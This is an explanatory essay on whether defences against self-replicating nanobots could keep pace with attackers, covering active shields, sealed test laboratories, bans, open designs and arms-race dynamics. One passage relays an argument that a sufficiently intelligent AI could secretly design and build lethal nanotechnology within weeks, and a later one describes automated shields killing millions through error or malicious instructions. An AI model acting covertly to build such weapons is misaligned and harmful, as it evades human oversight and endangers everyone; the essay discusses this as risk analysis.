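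Bostrom did not argue for this comparison in detail, but he gave a biological example of a defence falling behind. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Unlike an attacker, they were not trying to defeat the vaccine.

Finney made a more specific objection to Freitas's claim that people could easily conceive of defences using nanotechnology "of comparable sophistication" to the attack. He argued that Freitas's defenders were much more sophisticated than his replicators. The replicators used energy less efficiently than green plants, while the defenders could enter every plant and animal cell on Earth and remove intruders without killing the host. Finney thought the crude replicators would probably be built first. He also noted that Freitas had reversed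 a standard argument. People usually give replicators the advantage because they can destroy anything, while defenders have to preserve the intricate structure of living things. Freitas instead treated the replicator as the intricate machine, which the defenders only had to destroy.

Bradbury answered that the human immune system already polices the body's cells, using only a few per cent of the body's resources. This example shows that such a defence can exist, but it is little help in estimating how soon engineers could build one, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the immune system.

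The defenders might, however, have the easier machine to design. According to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research group quoted by Freitas and Merkle, a free-living replicator would have to move around, keep out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light, carry complete plans for itself, break down whatever it found into simple ingredients, and build new machines from them, all in one small package. A counter-nanobot made in a factory would have to recognise and disable replicators, but it would not need to carry plans for itself, break down raw material or build new machines.

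Bostrom's claim is plausible because an attacker needs only one working replicator, which then makes the rest, while defenders with a working counter-nanobot would still need sensors, factories, stocks and transport. The claim is weaker for the first, crudest replicators. If these gave off a lot of heat or could consume only asphalt, defenders could find them without inspecting every cell.

### Whether anyone could design a shield

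Some people have doubted that more time would help. Offutt (1989), in *Swamping AI-based design with computational complexity*, a post to a nanotechnology newsgroup, argued that even the most powerful AI could never design a working active shield. He compared the task to the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. He estimated that a random million-city version would take 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ supercomputers far more than a trillion years to solve, and he thought shield design was clearly harder.

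The newsgroup's moderator replied that this was true only of finding the best possible shield. Finding the best possible chess move is just as intractable, yet programs play chess well. The travelling salesman problem itself supports the moderator's point, since programs have found a route through 1.9 million real towns and cities that is provably within 0.05 per cent of the shortest. But a chess program can lose some games and still be good. An attacker would look for whatever replicator a particular shield handled worst, and might need only one.

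Offutt's other argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that designers would need to know how replicators behave inside living bodies, and could learn this only by infecting people with harmful machines over many years. Natural immune systems developed through that kind of trial and error. Offutt therefore wanted people to concentrate on simpler protections, such as fixed barriers and sterilisation.

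### Drexler's plan to prepare in advance

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler had already suggested a way to gain some of this knowledge safely. He expected one country or alliance to develop assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule, before any other, and wanted it to prepare active shields before the others caught up.

Engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems would test replicators and shields against each other in sealed laboratories about the size of a thumb. Each laboratory's working space, no wider than a human hair, would be surrounded by layers of sensors and a small incendiary charge. Results could come out as information, but any attempt to open the laboratory would set off the charge and destroy the contents. The most promising shields would then be tested in Earthlike environments in space.

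To gain time, the leaders would share assemblers that could make only approved products, and would destroy the records of how they had made the first assemblers. This would give others less reason to develop the technology themselves and make it harder for them to do so. Drexler admitted that this would only delay them.

The sealed laboratories would partly meet Offutt's objection, because researchers could see how replicators attacked human cells without infecting anyone. But their interiors would be only as wide as a hair, and some of the worst problems for a shield, such as wind and replicators hidden inside insects, appear only on a large scale. The tests in space might reveal these problems, but would take much longer.

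The plan also depends on the leaders staying ahead until the shield is finished. Drexler wrote that a country could once survive being several years behind in military technology, but that with fast replicators "a lag of a single day could be fatal". He was arguing against relying on a balance of power, but the point applies equally to leaders who lose their lead before the shield is ready. He also thought the leaders needed a comfortable lead, because people who feared losing the race might panic.

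Drexler expected the leaders to prevent any rival from catching up, so the shield would face only attacks prepared in secret with limited resources. This limit is less reassuring against replicators than against armies, because a kilogram of replicators would be easy to hide and enough to put a milligram at each of a million sites.

### Whether gradual progress would give enough warning

Bradbury thought a surprise attack was unlikely because the attackers would have to master nanotechnology before anyone else, use it to develop advanced weapons and build large numbers of them, all without anybody noticing. Their weapons would also have to act too fast for conventional forces to respond. Bradbury expected the developed countries to acquire the technology within a few years of one another, since they would all see its economic value. Even Yudkowsky, who was arguing against him, expected nanotechnology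 to produce better fighter jets before it produced replicators, so people would have been alarmed for about a year by then.

These conditions fit fighter jets better than replicators, which need no production line. Bradbury's argument is stronger for infrared sensors, which do not depend on nanotechnology, so governments could put them into orbit long before anyone could build a replicator. The counter-nanobots would still have to wait for nanotechnology.

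Some people now argue more broadly that nanotechnology will probably advance in small steps and spread across many countries, so people will see the dangers coming and build defences as they go. They therefore think it is a mistake to imagine advanced nanobots attacking a world with today's defences. The slow progress of atom-by-atom construction so far is consistent with this argument. But as the technology spreads, the number of potential attackers also grows, and people do not always prepare for dangers they see coming. When the Slammer computer worm arrived, many computer owners had not installed a free patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier.

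Advanced AI could make progress much less gradual. Yudkowsky has argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI could design lethal nanotechnology and secretly build it within days or weeks. Drexler hoped defenders would have the same speed. In his example, automated engineers working a million times as fast as people could do a million years of design work in one year.

If both sides had such systems, the defenders would still have more to build. Suppose a replicator takes ten years to design, and a shield takes 12 years to design and three more to build and distribute. The world would then be vulnerable for five years. If AI makes everyone's design work ten times as fast, the replicator is ready after one year and the shield after 4.2 years, so the period of vulnerability shrinks to 3.2 years but starts nine years earlier. If only the defenders have the AI, the shield is ready nearly six years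 before the replicator. COVID-19 vaccines took days to design but years to deliver, which suggests that construction and delivery would become the slow part.

Recent publications disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developing AI for defence may also speed up attacks, and cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity. *Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, argues that AI favours defenders in computer security, because defence depends on recognising patterns while attacks require creative deception, which AI models struggle with. This difficulty with deception is a limitation of particular models and may not last.

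The order in which the technologies arrive could matter too. *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) reports that Bostrom later argued that advanced AI should come before atom-by-atom manufacturing because it could help people manage the risks. If manufacturing came first, the faster computers it made possible could speed up AI development and leave people less time to make AI safe. Umbrello and Baum object that this argument assumes the manufacturing would be harmful overall without AI's help.

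### Whether defence has always followed offence

History gives some support to the idea that people eventually find a defence against each new weapon or disease, but the delay has varied enormously.

| Threat | When it appeared | When a defence appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Poison gas on the Western Front | April 1915 | Cloth pads within days, good respirators in 1916 |
| V-1 flying bomb | June 1944 | Defenders were shooting down most of them by late August 1944 |
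| Smallpox | More than a thousand years before the vaccine | Vaccine in 1796, eradication by 1980 |
| Nuclear missiles with intercontinental range | First test flight of such a missile in 1957 | None yet against a large attack |

Britain's defence against the V-1 flying bomb shows how fast a defence can improve when most of it already exists. Britain had radar, fast fighters and anti-aircraft guns before the first V-1 arrived, and new shells that exploded near a target made the guns far more effective. Even so, the improvement took more than two months, and thousands of people died.

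Gas masks did not end the contest either, because in July 1917 the German army began using mustard gas, which burned the skin as well as the lungs. Even after a defence exists, delivering it can take a long time. By a common estimate, smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, although the vaccine was already more than a hundred years old.

Missile defence remains incomplete more than 80 years after Germany fired the first V-2 ballistic missiles at London. Nobody shot down a V-2 in flight, and the attacks ended when Allied troops drove the launch crews out of range. Modern interceptors can destroy many shorter-range missiles. The United States has a few dozen interceptors for intercontinental missiles in Alaska and California, meant to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea. Russia could launch many more warheads than they could stop.

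The threat of retaliation has been the main protection against nuclear missiles, but it works only against an attacker who can be identified and wants to survive, so it would do little to stop somebody who released replicators anonymously or wanted to destroy everything. Luck has also helped. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* credits two Soviet officers with preventing nuclear war. Vasili Arkhipov refused to approve his submarine's nuclear attack during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and Stanislav Petrov disregarded a false warning of American missiles in 1983.

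A long record of survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each faced a 2 per cent chance every year of a war that killed everyone. After 80 years, only about 200 would still have people on them. Historians on each of those planets would find an unbroken record of survival, as they would if the danger had been negligible. Near misses can reveal more about the danger than survival does.

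In all four historical cases, people could also suffer terrible losses and try again. Bostrom pointed out that people have learned to manage epidemics, earthquakes and car accidents through trial and error. Nobody can learn from an error that kills everyone. The historical record is therefore evidence that defences are often possible, but not that the first attempt against replicators would succeed. No replicators exist yet, so there have been no near misses to learn from either.

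### What happens as both sides invest more

A more general argument is that time might eventually favour the defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examined what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They used formulas to calculate an attack's chance of success from each side's investment, and applied them to ground invasions and to cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both cases, growing investment favoured the attacker at low levels and the defender at high levels.

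A simplified version of the software case shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws. Each side searches independently and finds each flaw with the same probability. The defenders repair every flaw they find, so the attackers succeed if they find at least one that the defenders missed.

| Share of flaws each side finds, on average | Chance that the attackers succeed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
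| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

At first, more searching for flaws mainly gives the attackers more to exploit. Later, the defenders have repaired almost all the flaws, so most of those the attackers find are useless to them. A nanobot shield might follow the same pattern, where the flaws would be replicator designs that it cannot stop.

The result is encouraging only if people survive the period in the middle of the table, when attacks are most likely to succeed. Software companies can recover from years of successful attacks while they improve their security, but people might not survive the first successful replicator attack. The pattern also depends on the number of flaws. With 1,000 flaws instead of ten, the attackers' chance would not fall back below 10 per cent until each side had found 99.99 per cent of them. If attackers could invent new kinds of replicator without limit,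 their chance might never fall that low.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that defenders benefit only if they invest. This is a serious problem for defence against self-replicating nanobots, because none exist, and an attacker may invest while governments see no reason to.

The pattern does not hold for every weapon. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that Garfinkel and Dafoe found wide variation, with missiles probably favouring the attacker. It also argues that a lead matters less as a technology nears its performance limit, because latecomers can build nearly the same thing. The outcome then depends on whether the technology itself favours attack or defence. This is a problem for Drexler's hope that a million years' worth of design would produce a shield against every physically possible threat. If an attacker could build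 a near-perfect replicator with far less work, the defenders' extra design time might add little.

### Banning replicators without blocking the defence

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that the aim should be to shift the balance further towards defence, whichever side currently has the advantage. One way to do this with nanotechnology would be to hold back the attackers while the defenders work.

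Drexler thought that banning the whole field would fail. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with medical, economic or military benefits, so governments would struggle to agree where to stop. Inspectors could not rule out that a laboratory somewhere was working on something microscopic. A ban that succeeded only in democracies would give the lead to more repressive states. Enforcing one everywhere would require conquering countries that had nuclear weapons, or policing the world on a totalitarian scale. Bradbury pointed out that atomic force microscopes, which can move single atoms, depend on crystals that people can grow from common elements.

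Freitas and Merkle quote a historical argument from the law professor Glenn Reynolds. In 1875 Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets, and Reynolds says that as a result "German missiles bombarded London rather than the other way around". This is weak evidence, because the German army paid for the V-2 and Britain's ban on private experiments did not stop its government from developing rockets. British missiles also would not have protected London, because nobody could yet shoot down a ballistic missile. At most, the example shows how a country can fall behind in weapons.

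In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) notes that the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after countries agreed in 1972 to ban such weapons. Hughes also argues that a complete ban on work with smallpox or anthrax would prevent researchers from developing vaccines and detectors, and that a complete ban on nanotechnology would block defences in the same way.

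These objections are strongest against a total ban. Drexler favoured "intelligently targeted delay", and in 2004 he and Phoenix wrote that governments should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. Freitas and Merkle compared this approach to the regulation of explosives. Anyone can buy a highway flare, but in most American states only licensed professionals can use large fireworks, and only a few governments have nuclear weapons.

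A narrow ban might stop careless hobbyists, but it would not stop a determined government. The Soviet Union broke the 1972 convention even though that ban was also narrow, allowing medical and defensive research. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology feared that amateurs would release many modified replicators, much as amateurs release computer viruses written by more skilled programmers. Reducing that risk would lower p, the yearly chance of a release, even if secret programmes continued.

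A moratorium would help only if defenders used the delay to prepare. If it postponed both the first replicator and the shield by five years, the period of vulnerability would be just as long. The ban would therefore have to allow research on counter-nanobots, and some of that research would require replicators to test them against, as in Drexler's sealed laboratories. The laboratories preparing the defence could then be the first places from which somebody could steal a replicator.

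### Sharing the designs

Bradbury proposed that international teams develop defensive designs and publish them for anyone to use. Publication would let many people look for mistakes and would give every country a defence it could build, but it would also let attackers study the designs.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) discusses when such openness helps and describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's contrast between software and land mines. Publishing software code tends to help defenders, because attackers would probably find the flaws anyway and programmers can fix the ones they know about. An army gains little from publishing a map of its minefields, because outsiders have little to teach it and the enemy can use the map to walk around the mines.

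A good reason to publish the basic designs of counter-nanobots before production begins is that critics could find flaws while engineers can still correct them cheaply. Once factories have made millions of tonnes of the machines, correcting a flaw might take months, and an attacker who found it first could exploit it in the meantime. The codes that identify friendly machines should stay secret, because publishing them would mainly help attackers.

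### A shield that looks like a weapon

Countries might race to build shields because they fear one another. Bostrom warned that even if defences against small attacks came first, states with nanotechnology might begin an arms race more dangerous than the nuclear one. Each state would have strong reasons to build more weapons and, in a crisis, to strike first.

Umbrello and Baum think the fear of an arms race may be exaggerated. They count ten countries, out of roughly 200, that have built nuclear weapons, and only two that pursued an open-ended nuclear arms race. They also expect atom-by-atom manufacturing to help governments detect hidden weapons and develop countermeasures. These are good reasons to doubt that an arms race is inevitable. But the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a country can pursue an arms race in secret, and replicators would be easier to hide than missiles.

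A defence can make an attack more likely. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because a country with a good defence might feel safe enough to attack first. Drexler saw the same problem in plans for defences in space, which he said would "smell of offense" because a system that can destroy missiles can usually also destroy an opponent's defences.

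He proposed an automatic system that would fire only at a mass launch of missiles and could not tell one country's missiles from another's. No general would command it. Rival governments could inspect its design and production, or help to build it, without learning how to make every part.

Counter-nanobots would be harder for a rival to accept than interceptors in space. To protect the whole biosphere, they would have to work in every country's soil and crops, and perhaps in people's bodies. Inspecting the design would not be enough to reassure a rival if the owner could change the machines' instructions later. Radio updates meant to help the machines recognise a new replicator could also be used to give them a new target.

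A 2004 article on Nanotechnology Now argued that a counterattack against replicators would have to be immediate, leaving no time to check whether the alarm was real. If a computer made the decision, a software error or malicious instructions could kill millions of people. The article described active shields as weapons of mass destruction controlled by non-human intelligences.

The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, suggests dividing control among several groups, whose parts of the shield would keep one another in check, as the parts of Marlow's superswarm would. No single owner would then have to be trusted. However, parts that could destroy a rogue shield could also destroy one that was working properly, so each owner would still have some reason to fear the others and strike first.

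Building the shield together from the start might reduce that fear. Drexler thought this could be at least as easy as arms control, because verifying an agreement to limit nanotechnology would require experts to work constantly in each other's laboratories anyway. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had flown a joint space mission in the 1970s despite the Cold War. Negotiating a joint shield could take years, but this would not lengthen the period of vulnerability if governments agreed early enough to build the shield before anyone could make a replicator.
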